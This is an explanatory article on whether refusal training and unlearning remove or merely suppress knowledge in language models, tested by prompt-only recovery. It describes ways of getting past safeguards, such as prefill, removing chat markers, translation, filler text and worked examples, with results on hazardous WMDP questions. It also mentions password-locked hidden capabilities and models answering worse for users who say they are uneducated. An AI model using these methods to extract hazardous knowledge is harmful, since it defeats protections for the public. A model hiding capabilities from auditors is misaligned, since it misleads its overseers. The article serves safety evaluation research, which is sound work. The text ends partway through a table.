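# Recovering suppressed knowledge by prompting alone, as a test of how deep safety training goes

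## How a model comes to know something and not say it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than their developers could read, and some of what they learn is information the developers would prefer them not to give out. Developers usually respond with more training, which either teaches the model to refuse certain requests or aims to make it lose a whole subject, which researchers call unlearning. From outside, a model that has lost the knowledge can look the same as one that still has it but has stopped expressing it, so failed unlearning can look like success. Prompt-only recovery is one way to tell the two apart. The tester leaves the model unchanged, varies the text it is given, and checks whether the knowledge comes back.

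As a harmless example, suppose a model was trained on thousands of accounts of the Great Fire of London, and its developers then train it to deny any knowledge of the fire. When asked for the year, it now replies that it has no record of such an event. The training may have erased the date from the model (removal), or left it in place and made the model less likely to produce it (suppression). The denial is consistent with both. But if the same model is given the opening of an encyclopedia article about seventeenth-century London, with no hint of the date, and continues it by writing that the city burned in 1666, then the date was still in the model.

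In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of open Chinese models that often deny or distort facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer questions about the protests correctly, which the researchers took as a sign that the models know the facts and that training suppresses this knowledge.

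Whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed matters most when it is dangerous. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, and people keep finding new ones. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning gives deeper protection, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal hazardous knowledge it doesn't have. This argument holds only if unlearning removes the knowledge rather than suppressing it.

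### Where the facts come from

A language model consists of a very large number of weights, which are numbers, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The Great Fire of London broke out in", a model trained on a large amount of text assigns most of the probability to the tokens that spell 1666.

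A model's knowledge of a fact shows up only as a high probability of certain text in some contexts, not as a readable entry in the weights, and that probability can vary greatly with the context. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prefix announcing a text about biology, which makes a chapter from a biology textbook much more probable than a news article about finance. The same weights can therefore make an answer likely after one opening and unlikely after another, so a change of prompt is worth trying.

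Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights little by little so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a corpus of text. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, describe this corpus as including all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a great many websites. The model learns most of its facts at this stage, since predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article often requires them. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular disposition to be helpful or careful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to correct this mismatch between predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

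Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it has traditionally been used to shape a model's behaviour. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it as selecting the responses people want from a much wider range of knowledge and abilities. They write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it half the time. Post-training can also add to a model's abilities. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training too.

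### Training a model towards some answers and away from others

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means training it further on a relatively small, chosen set of examples. Contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earned higher predicted scores. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively, far less data than pretraining.

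The third step usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier output probabilities, and the penalty has a consequence for stored knowledge. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal result of such training has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the earlier model gave to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the old probabilities by factors that, with finite rewards, never reduce one to zero. Suppose that the date 1666 was at first 900 times as likely as a denial, that the denial earns one more point of reward, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the denial over the date by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The denial ends up roughly 24 times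 as likely as the date, so the date still appears in about one reply in 25. Real training only approximates this result, and the formula treats each prompt separately, but nothing in the objective requires training to remove the date from the weights.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

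Refusal training uses these tools more narrowly, to get a model to decline certain requests. Developers can fine-tune on examples of requests followed by refusals, or train on comparisons in which a refusal is the preferred answer. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, built a dataset of such comparisons. They had GPT-4 write questions from documents on hazardous topics, then marked one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred answer and the correct answer as the rejected one. For questions on harmless topics, they swapped the labels. To do well on both sets, a model has to tell the topics apart, and the training data includes the hazardous answers throughout, as answers to avoid.

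### Unlearning

Unlearning has a more ambitious target. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal as a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted material (the forget set) but with everything else (the retain set). Retraining is usually too expensive, so practical methods adjust the finished model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) writes the general recipe as a weighted sum of two losses, one that rewards forgetting on the forget set and one that rewards unchanged performance on the retain set.

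Four methods come up constantly in this research:

- Gradient difference runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that its text becomes less probable, while training normally on the retain set.
- NPO (negative preference optimization) lowers the probability of each forget-set answer relative to the original model, with a push that fades once the answer has become improbable.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the weights so that hazardous text drives the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, towards a fixed random direction, while harmless text leaves them roughly where they were.
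- ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to treat text on the unwanted subject more as the original model would if a novice had written it, and less as it would if an expert had.

Three of these objectives score the model's output probabilities on the forget set, and RMU scores its activations there. None of them measures whether the weights still contain the information, so a model could in principle satisfy any of them by suppressing it. NPO most clearly resembles safety training, because Zhang and colleagues derived it from DPO by dropping the preferred answer and keeping the rejected one. Łucki and colleagues therefore ask whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or obscures it, much as refusal training does.

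The stated goal of machine unlearning is ambiguous. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) says that a system that has forgotten something should neither exhibit nor retain it, but it also describes the task as "deliberate suppression or removal". It adds that a model may rebuild a hazardous capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it was supposed to keep. This problem hardly arises when the aim is privacy, because a person's records are identifiable items of data.

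### Two benchmarks and a floor of 25%

To find out whether a model has lost knowledge, testers need questions with known answers. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) to measure what models acquire in pretraining. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), by Li and colleagues, does the same for hazardous subjects. The published version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. So that the benchmark can be public, the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most sensitive information rather than the information itself. Studies of unlearning normally report accuracy on both benchmarks, which should fall on WMDP and stay the same on MMLU.

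Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score 62.5%. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MMLU in 2020, its three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. Zephyr-7B, a small open model used in several unlearning studies, scored 63.7% on the biology part of WMDP before Li and colleagues applied unlearning, so its score could fall by about 39 points before reaching chance.

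Refusing does not push the score any lower, because the usual scoring method does not use a written reply. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the highest as the answer. Łucki and colleagues adopted this rule to detect knowledge that might remain behind a refusal. A model can still score slightly under 25% by chance, because the standard error of a pure guesser's score on 1,273 questions is about 1.2 points. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since a model can hardly avoid the right answers consistently without some information about which ones they are.

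### What counts as prompt-only

A recovery is prompt-only when the tester changes only the model's input and does not directly edit its weights or activations. A different prompt will still produce different activations, which the definition allows.

Rewording the question is the simplest prompting intervention. A tester can also add context, such as a related document, give worked examples of questions with answers, or write a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Casademunt and colleagues tried system prompts and worked examples on Qwen3. The system prompts asked for honest or accurate information, and the worked examples were 16 correct answers that the model had given to questions from an unrelated test.

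Prefill means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. This changes only the model's input, because the model receives a single stream of tokens and processes the opening words of an answer like any others. Dropping the chat format also changes only the input, by removing the special markers that normally separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Casademunt and colleagues suspected that censorship training acts specifically on the assistant's turn. Without the markers, the model continues a piece of text, as it did in pretraining.

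Repeated sampling leaves even the input unchanged. The software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a tester can collect many different replies to one prompt. Casademunt and colleagues drew ten replies per question, pooled them, and counted a fact as mentioned if the replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. A date that appears in one reply out of 25 on average has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in fifty replies.

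Prompting alone excludes fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights; pruning, which deletes some of them; and edits to the activations while the model runs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) draws the same boundary between "input-space" attacks and "model tampering", with five techniques in the first group and six in the second. One of the six tampering techniques is a close call because it leaves the weights unchanged. A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, and the tester perturbs those numbers directly. In general, though, no typed text would produce the perturbed values.

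Some methods of searching for prompts use a copy of the model's weights to work out which changes of wording would make the wanted output more probable. The result is still a string of text that anyone can give to an unmodified copy of the model, so Che and colleagues class these prompts with other methods that act through the input. Such a prompt is weak evidence about what a casual user would come across, but it is as good as a handwritten prompt as evidence of what the weights contain, provided the search has not put the answer into the string.

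## What a recovered answer proves, and what a failed attempt does not

A language model's output depends on its weights, its input and the random numbers the software uses to choose tokens. In the Great Fire example, the model first denied knowing of any fire and later gave the date. The opening of the encyclopedia article in the prompt did not contain the date. The model might have guessed 1666 by luck, but luck becomes less plausible the more specific the answer is. If it wasn't luck, the date came from the weights, and because the tester did not change them between the two responses, they already held the date at the time of the denial.

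A tester has to check these steps in each case. If the opening had mentioned that the fire came a year after the Great Plague, a model that knew the date of the plague could have worked out the rest, and the prompt would have supplied part of the answer. A model connected to a search engine might have taken the date from its search results. Luck also matters more than it seems when testers sample repeatedly. Suppose a model knows only that the fire happened in the seventeenth century and picks a year from that century at random. It will be right once in a hundred replies on average, but a tester who draws fifty replies and accepts any hit will see the correct year about 40% of the time.

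Even a sound recovery doesn't show how the weights store the information. The model might have lost the direct link between the Great Fire of London and 1666 and still work out the year from what it knows about Samuel Pepys's diary. The weights contain the date either way, so it counts as stored knowledge. A developer who wanted to erase it would have to decide whether to erase what the model knows about the diary too. Barez and colleagues raised the same problem about hazardous knowledge that can be derived from harmless facts.

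### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to do this, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

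A model can have abilities it doesn't show even if no one trained it to hide them. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding by Perez and others that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. The Greenblatt team calls a capability hidden if some prompt elicits it but the developer or auditor doesn't know which one, so a capability can be hidden from one person and not from another. They built models with hidden capabilities by training them to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

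The condition on prompts is easier to apply to arbitrary facts than to skills. A tester can usually see whether a prompt hints at the year of the fire. But a long prompt of worked translations might partly teach a model to translate and partly bring out an ability it already had, and these effects are hard to separate.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* offers another account of capability, roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this account, a refusal looks like a failure to try, and a good prompt gets the model to try. But a model can store a fact without reliably producing it. If it gives the right date in one reply out of 25, and the other 24 are denials rather than wrong dates, the one correct reply is good evidence that the date is in the weights.

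The definition of possession used by Greenblatt and colleagues is also narrower than stored knowledge in one respect, because it leaves out anything that fine-tuning would bring out but no prompt would. If a tester could try every possible prompt and all of them failed, the model would not possess the capability in this sense, but its weights might still carry the information.

### When the information is gone

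*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal in terms of a model's weights, not its responses to prompts. Its example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. One developer pretrains a model and then applies unlearning, repeating the whole process many times. Another developer does the same in a hypothetical world that differs only in that the WHO was founded in 1949. Because training involves chance, the final weights vary from run to run in both worlds. If unlearning removed the information, the weights have the same distribution in both worlds, and someone who examined one set of weights could only guess which world it came from.

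In symbols, the condition is

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer to the question, $\theta$ is the weights after the initial training, and $U$ is the unlearning process. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely answers, it can be at most one bit. It is zero only if the weights are no help at all.

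This definition gives the argument about the Great Fire a firmer basis. Processing the weights cannot produce more information about $Y$ than they contain (the data-processing inequality), and running a model on a prompt is a form of processing. If the model would answer 1948 in one world and 1949 in the other, the mutual information is above zero. This holds even if someone used the weights to find the prompt, as long as nobody used the answer. If someone adjusted the prompt until the model said "1948", the prompt depends on the answer, so the output may reflect the prompt and not the weights.

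Testers can't rerun history with a different founding year for the WHO, so they ask about many separate facts instead. Deeb and Roger reason that high accuracy on independent questions means a lot of information remains, while accuracy near chance means there is probably little. They restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge can rule out some answers, such as the WHO being founded a million years ago. They concede that safety doesn't strictly require removal, since making information hard enough to reach might be sufficient, but they argue that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach.

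Many researchers hold unlearning to a different standard, which a recovered answer doesn't always violate. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" should apply only when the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Suppose a developer deletes one encyclopedia article about the WHO, while a hundred other pages in the training data give the founding year. A retrained model would still answer 1948, so recovering that answer would show that the weights carry the date, but it would not count against the unlearning. When the aim is to keep hazardous knowledge from people who would misuse it, whether the weights carry the knowledge matters more, because those people can use it whichever document it came from.

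By this stricter usage, much of what researchers call unlearning doesn't qualify. Yoon and colleagues classify NPO as suppressing the likelihood of outputs and RMU as obfuscating internal representations, and they describe WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removal methods, which aim to eliminate the influence of training data on the parameters, from suppression methods, which target the outputs.

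Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that after real unlearning, a model should be as unsure of a fact as one that never saw it. Obfuscation instead adds false or irrelevant facts, which make the model less likely to give the true one but don't remove it. They tested this by trying to make a Llama model with about 8 billion weights forget real people described on Wikipedia. An obfuscation method that attached other people's details to each person's name made the model's free-form answers far less like the correct ones. But on multiple-choice questions with five options, the model still scored 37%, compared with 74% originally and 20% for guessing, so listing the options recovered some knowledge that open questions did not.

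Their own method brought the score down to 19%, but this is not conclusive evidence of removal, because the method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options. When the researchers made the model answer yes or no, it said yes to 78% of the true answers about a person, and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. With only 23 questions about true answers, the difference could be chance, and the model could also have guessed some nationalities from names. Still, the weights may hold the information even when the model spreads its probability evenly on one kind of question. Sun and colleagues see no clear boundary between unlearning and obfuscation, and expect that enough obfuscation would amount to removal.

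### How much a prompt can carry

A prompt tuned towards a known answer can supply only a limited amount of information. An answer to a four-option question carries two bits, since two yes-or-no choices pick out one option from four. A birth date within a given century carries about 15 bits. If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each token in a prompt can also carry up to about 15 bits, and ten tokens up to about 150. In principle, a single well-chosen token could therefore supply a birth date, or the answer to a four-option question, which needs far less information.

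When a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long passage word for word, this can show that most of the information came from the weights. Suppose a model that had never seen a certain 200-token passage would need about three bits per token to predict it, or 600 bits in all. A ten-token prompt could hold at most a quarter of that, so if it makes a model reproduce the passage, the weights must have supplied the rest.

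These figures are upper limits, and most prompts fall far below them. A prompt written by somebody who doesn't know the answer carries no information about it, however long it is. The answer key to all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP comes to 2,546 bits. One ten-token prompt used for the whole test cannot contain that much, but separate prompts tuned for each question easily could.

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens without a tight limit. A soft token is a list of numbers that the tester feeds directly into the model in place of a word and adjusts until the model produces a chosen text. This counts as tampering, not prompting. The researchers used soft tokens to make versions of Llama 2 state facts about invented authors. The version that had learned these facts needed 2.95 soft tokens on average,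 the versions after unlearning needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and the original model, which had never been trained on them, needed 3.07. None of these differences was statistically significant.

One soft token was also enough to make a model output 150 random characters, which were certainly not in the training data, and ten soft tokens produced more than 400. This is less surprising given that a soft token in models of this size consists of 4,096 numbers, which take up about 65,000 bits at ordinary precision, while 150 random characters take up fewer than 1,000. Chen and colleagues note that searches limited to real tokens are weaker, which might make those searches better suited to auditing.

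Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned the same idea into a measure. They objected to the rule that a model has memorised a text if some prompt elicits it, because the prompt could simply contain the text and an instruction to repeat it. Their adversarial compression ratio takes the length of the prompt into account:

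$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $|x^*|$ is the number in the shortest prompt that makes model $M$ output exactly that text when it always picks the most probable token. If the shortest such prompt for a 30-token quotation has five tokens, the ratio $|y|/|x^*|$ is 6. In their experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues counted a text as memorised if the ratio was above 1.

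In tests on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, the search never found a prompt shorter than the target for random token sequences, or for sentences from news articles published after the models' training. By this measure, Pythia-1.4B had memorised 47% of a set of famous quotations, but only 11% of their paraphrases. The ratio therefore detects memorised wording, and would mostly miss a model that knew only the gist of a text.

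Counting tokens is a crude way to measure information. An arbitrary string of tokens can carry more information per token than ordinary prose, so a prompt slightly shorter than the passage may be able to encode all of it. Schwarzschild and colleagues discuss stricter thresholds, such as the ratio an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, and far fewer texts pass those. They also point out that a request to count from 1 to 1,000 gets a very high compression ratio even though the model need not have memorised the sequence. The failure of unseen news to compress is better evidence than the threshold itself, because it shows that, in practice, the searches did not pack whole sentences into shorter prompts.

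The measure detected much in unlearned models that ordinary questions missed. Eldan and Russinovich had trained a Llama 2 chat model to forget Harry Potter, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found almost as much Harry Potter text compressible afterwards as before. They also tried prompts tuned to force an affirmative reply. The tuning used no information about the correct answers, so the prompts could not have supplied them. These prompts elicited 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one.

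In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on facts about invented authors, then ran training in reverse on some of those facts. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of the affected answers exactly, so the unlearning would have looked finished on a test of exact completion. But prompts shorter than the answers could still elicit a considerable share of them.

### Why a failure counts for less

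A search for a short prompt that produces a given text can only show that the shortest such prompt is no longer than the best one found. If the search fails, a short prompt may still exist, and the same is true of any attempt to recover knowledge by prompting alone. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $10^{45}$ prompts, which is too many to try them all. Failed attempts therefore cannot prove that the model lacks the knowledge, however many there are, although one success is enough to prove that the knowledge is stored if the conditions hold.

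Deeb and Roger note that RMU stood up well to many automated attacks, but other researchers later got past it with handwritten ones. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that known jailbreaks give only a lower bound on what a model could reveal, because people keep discovering new ones.

Drawing more replies may not help much. In the earlier RLHF example, one extra point of reward for a denial left the date 1666 in about one reply in 25. With two extra points, by the same formula, it would appear in about one in 540,000, and a tester who drew a thousand replies would have a 0.2% chance of seeing it.

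Models can also fail to produce what they know even when no training has suppressed it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions on facts such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list and scored all the candidates with a classifier trained on the model's activations for other questions. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, and some of these rankings may be luck, but a model may still have stored an answer that it fails to produce in a thousand attempts.

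Probabilities make the asymmetry easier to see. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that before testing, a tester thinks it 50% likely that the knowledge is still in the weights. If it is, the prompts recover it 60% of the time, which is the test's sensitivity. If it isn't, they seem to recover it 5% of the time anyway, because of a lucky guess or a prompt that gave something away. Bayes' rule then gives

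$$P(\text{stored} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.92$$

$$P(\text{stored} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

A success raises the tester's belief from 50% to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 30%. The success is not proof here because the tester cannot be certain that the conditions for a sound recovery hold. If false positives happened 30% of the time, a success would raise the belief to only 67%.

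How strong a failure is as evidence depends mostly on sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 95% and the other numbers unchanged, a failure would lower the belief to 5%. But testers rarely know the sensitivity of their prompts, and they can estimate it only on models known to contain hidden knowledge.

Repeated failures count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Two independent failures of the original test would lower the belief from 50% to 15%, and three would lower it to 7%. But a model that resists one rewording of a question will probably resist the next one too, and if two prompts always succeed or fail together, the second adds no evidence. The failure of five different kinds of attack is therefore stronger evidence than the failure of five hundred variations of one, at least when each kind has some chance of working.

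### Partial recoveries

On a benchmark, a prompt often brings back part of what the model lost. The recovery fraction expresses this as a share of the accuracy lost in unlearning:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Suppose unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology part of WMDP from 63.7% to 30%, and a prompt raised it to 45%. The model would have regained 15 of the 33.7 points it had lost, a recovery fraction of about 45%. The fraction is unreliable when unlearning had little effect. If the model lost only five points, an error of one point in the score after prompting changes the fraction by 20 percentage points.

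Deeb and Roger report a "recovery rate", which is a different ratio and not directly comparable. They retrain the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts, measure its accuracy on others, and divide this by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. They don't subtract the unlearned model's initial score. A model that guessed at random before and after retraining would score 25%, so against an original score of 63.7% it would have a recovery rate of 39%, even though it had recovered nothing.

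Their ratio has the advantage of accounting for any improvement that retraining makes to the original model, because it divides by that model's retrained score. Prompts can also improve the original model, because worked examples may help any model with the format of a test. A tester who reports a recovery fraction should therefore also run the prompt on the original model, to see how much of the gain is unrelated to unlearning.

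### Three meanings of "deep"

Researchers call safety training deep or shallow in three different senses. Those who study refusals often mean how far into the answer the change reaches. Training is shallow in this sense if it has taught a model to open with an apology, but the model would continue much as before after any other opening. Researchers can measure this by comparing the model's probabilities before and after training, token by token.

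Depth can also mean how far into the network the change reaches. A model computes its output in layers, each of which works on the activations from the one before. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy the unlearned model's activations, one layer at a time, into a model that still knows the material, and measure how much this damages its predictions. They compare this with the damage caused by activations from a model that never saw the material. The resulting score runs from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it is erased to the level of the model that never had it. In one model they had trained to reply "I don't know", the depth varied greatly with the type of question, averaging 0.62 on yes-no questions but less than 0.05 on questions with other kinds of answer, such as names and book titles.

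The remaining sense is whether the information is gone. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) use "shallow unlearning" for training that changes a model's outputs without completely removing the influence of the forget set. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the forget set, and the classifiers still worked after every major unlearning method they tried. Their estimate of the remaining information is a lower bound, so a high value is a warning, but a low value doesn't show that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger use the unknown $Y$ for the answer to a question, whereas Goel and colleagues use it for whether the model was supposed to forget a given text. A model's activations might reveal that without containing enough information to answer questions about the text.

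Training can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another. It could alter every word of an answer, by teaching the model a fluent false history of London, and still leave the true date in the weights. It could also change the activations in every layer in a way that further computation could reverse. Prompt-only recovery most directly tests whether the information is gone. A success shows that it isn't, but gives little indication of which layers the training changed. When the successful prompt is a prefill, the success is also evidence about how far into the answer the training's effect extends, because it shows that the model's behaviour after that opening still depends on what it knew before.

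## False recoveries: prompts that supply the answer and scores that reward guessing

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that prompts seem to recover absent knowledge 5% of the time. The real rate depends on how testers write their prompts and score the replies, and it can be much higher. A prompt may give the answer away, or teach the model something it no longer knew. A scoring rule may count lucky guesses as knowledge, or count a change in the format of the replies as a change in what the model knows.

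### Prompts that give the answer away

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) wanted a harder test of unlearned models than the plain WMDP questions. In one method they tried, a language model drafts a passage to put before the question, the unlearned model answers, a judge model scores the attempt, and the first model uses the score to improve the draft. Diamant and colleagues dropped this method because the drafts often leaked clues or partial answers.

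One question asked which of four substances is not a component of the usual acellular vaccines against whooping cough. The passage before it named the one that these vaccines don't contain. The researchers could catch cases like this by checking whether a reply repeated a fact from the prompt, but they had no similar check for hints. Another question asked how strains of the whooping cough bacterium escape vaccine immunity, and the passage before it mentioned that the strains change their surface proteins. The passage didn't name any of the options, but it made some of them more plausible than others.

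A language model used to write the prompts may well know the answer, since it has not undergone unlearning. Part of what looks like the unlearned model's knowledge may then come from the model writing the prompts. The scoring loop makes this worse because a draft that gives the answer away is likely to score high, and later drafts build on high-scoring ones.

Worked examples can also leak answers if they come from the same test, because knowing what a vaccine contains may help with a question about how bacteria evade it. Diamant and colleagues put worked examples before the WMDP biology questions. A version of the Zephyr model unlearned with ELM scored 27% without examples, 40% with other questions from WMDP, 47% with harmless expert-level questions on neighbouring topics, and 56% with questions from school and college biology. None of these examples raised the score of the original Zephyr,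 which was 66% without them. If the examples had worked by leaking answers, those from the test itself should have helped most, but they helped least, so the recovery was probably real.

### Teaching the model again

A prompt can also restore an ability without containing the answer to any particular question. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user can supply removed knowledge through the prompt, after which the model behaves as if it had never lost it. In the paper's example, a model understands a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger, but not "big" and "striped", which the model needs for zebras. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

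In symbols, if $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the inputs that concern the removed knowledge, the user is looking for a prompt such that

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

Shumailov and colleagues argue, without experiments, that a prompt can teach a model what unlearning removed. Their argument requires only that models can learn from their context, which they plainly can. It applies even to exact unlearning. A model retrained without a single mention of tigers could still learn about them from the prompt, so success with such a prompt doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. For a tester who wants to know what the weights contain, that success is a false positive. The possibility of reteaching is also a real weakness of unlearning for developers worried about misuse, and Shumailov and colleagues conclude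 that developers will also have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out.

### Controls on the prompt

The simplest control is a prompt unrelated to the subject. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, put meaningless filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before WMDP biology questions. A version of Zephyr unlearned with ELM answered 57% of the questions correctly with Hindi filler, compared with about 30% without filler. The filler contained no biology, so it can't have supplied the answers. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, similarly used worked examples from unrelated subjects, such as law and elementary mathematics, in their prompts.

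A tester who tunes a prompt by automatic search can control for leaked answers by tuning it on some questions and scoring it on others. Diamant and colleagues searched for an opening passage using a sample of questions that the original model got right and the unlearned one got wrong, then put the same passage before every question in the test. These passages were at least 100 tokens long, enough in principle to encode more than half of the answer key to the biology questions, so their length alone doesn't rule out leakage. But tuning on one question can't put the answer to an unrelated one into the passage. The full test included the questions used for tuning, and leaving them out would have made the control cleaner.

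Choosing the best of many prompts also inflates the result. For each unlearned model, Doshi and Cooper Stickland report the highest score from all their rewordings and sets of examples. If a tester tries 20 prompts on a model that guesses at random on 1,273 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the best of the 20 will average about 27.3% rather than 25%. The extra two points would matter little for a model that reaches 57%, but they could be mistaken for a partial recovery in one that stays near chance. A tester can avoid this by choosing the best prompt on half the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

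Another control is to run the same prompt on a model that never had the knowledge. If its score rises too, either the prompt is supplying answers or the scoring is rewarding guesses. Retraining a model without the knowledge is expensive, so such models exist mainly for small benchmarks.

### Reading the answer from the text or from the probabilities

Studies of unlearning usually score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D, but a tester can also let the model write a reply and look for a letter in it. The second method counts refusals and gibberish as wrong answers, so a model can score far below the 25% expected from guessing and later appear to recover knowledge just because it has started to answer.

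Doshi and Cooper Stickland scored the models' written answers. They tested RMU and LLMU, an older method based on running training in reverse, and selected unlearned models that scored below 20%. Rewording the questions, translating them or putting five worked examples in front raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. The largest gain came from translating the cybersecurity questions in WMDP into Farsi, which raised accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%, still less than someone guessing every answer would be expected to score.

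A score of this kind is a product of two numbers:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{share of questions answered} \times \text{accuracy when answered}$$

Doshi and Cooper Stickland report overall accuracy and accuracy on the questions the model answered. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions answered. If we assume the new prompt didn't change how many of the previously answered questions the model got right, we can also estimate how often the additional answers were right. The table applies this to three of their results.

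| Model and prompt | Overall accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy of additional answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 after LLMU, cybersecurity questions translated into Farsi | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 47% |
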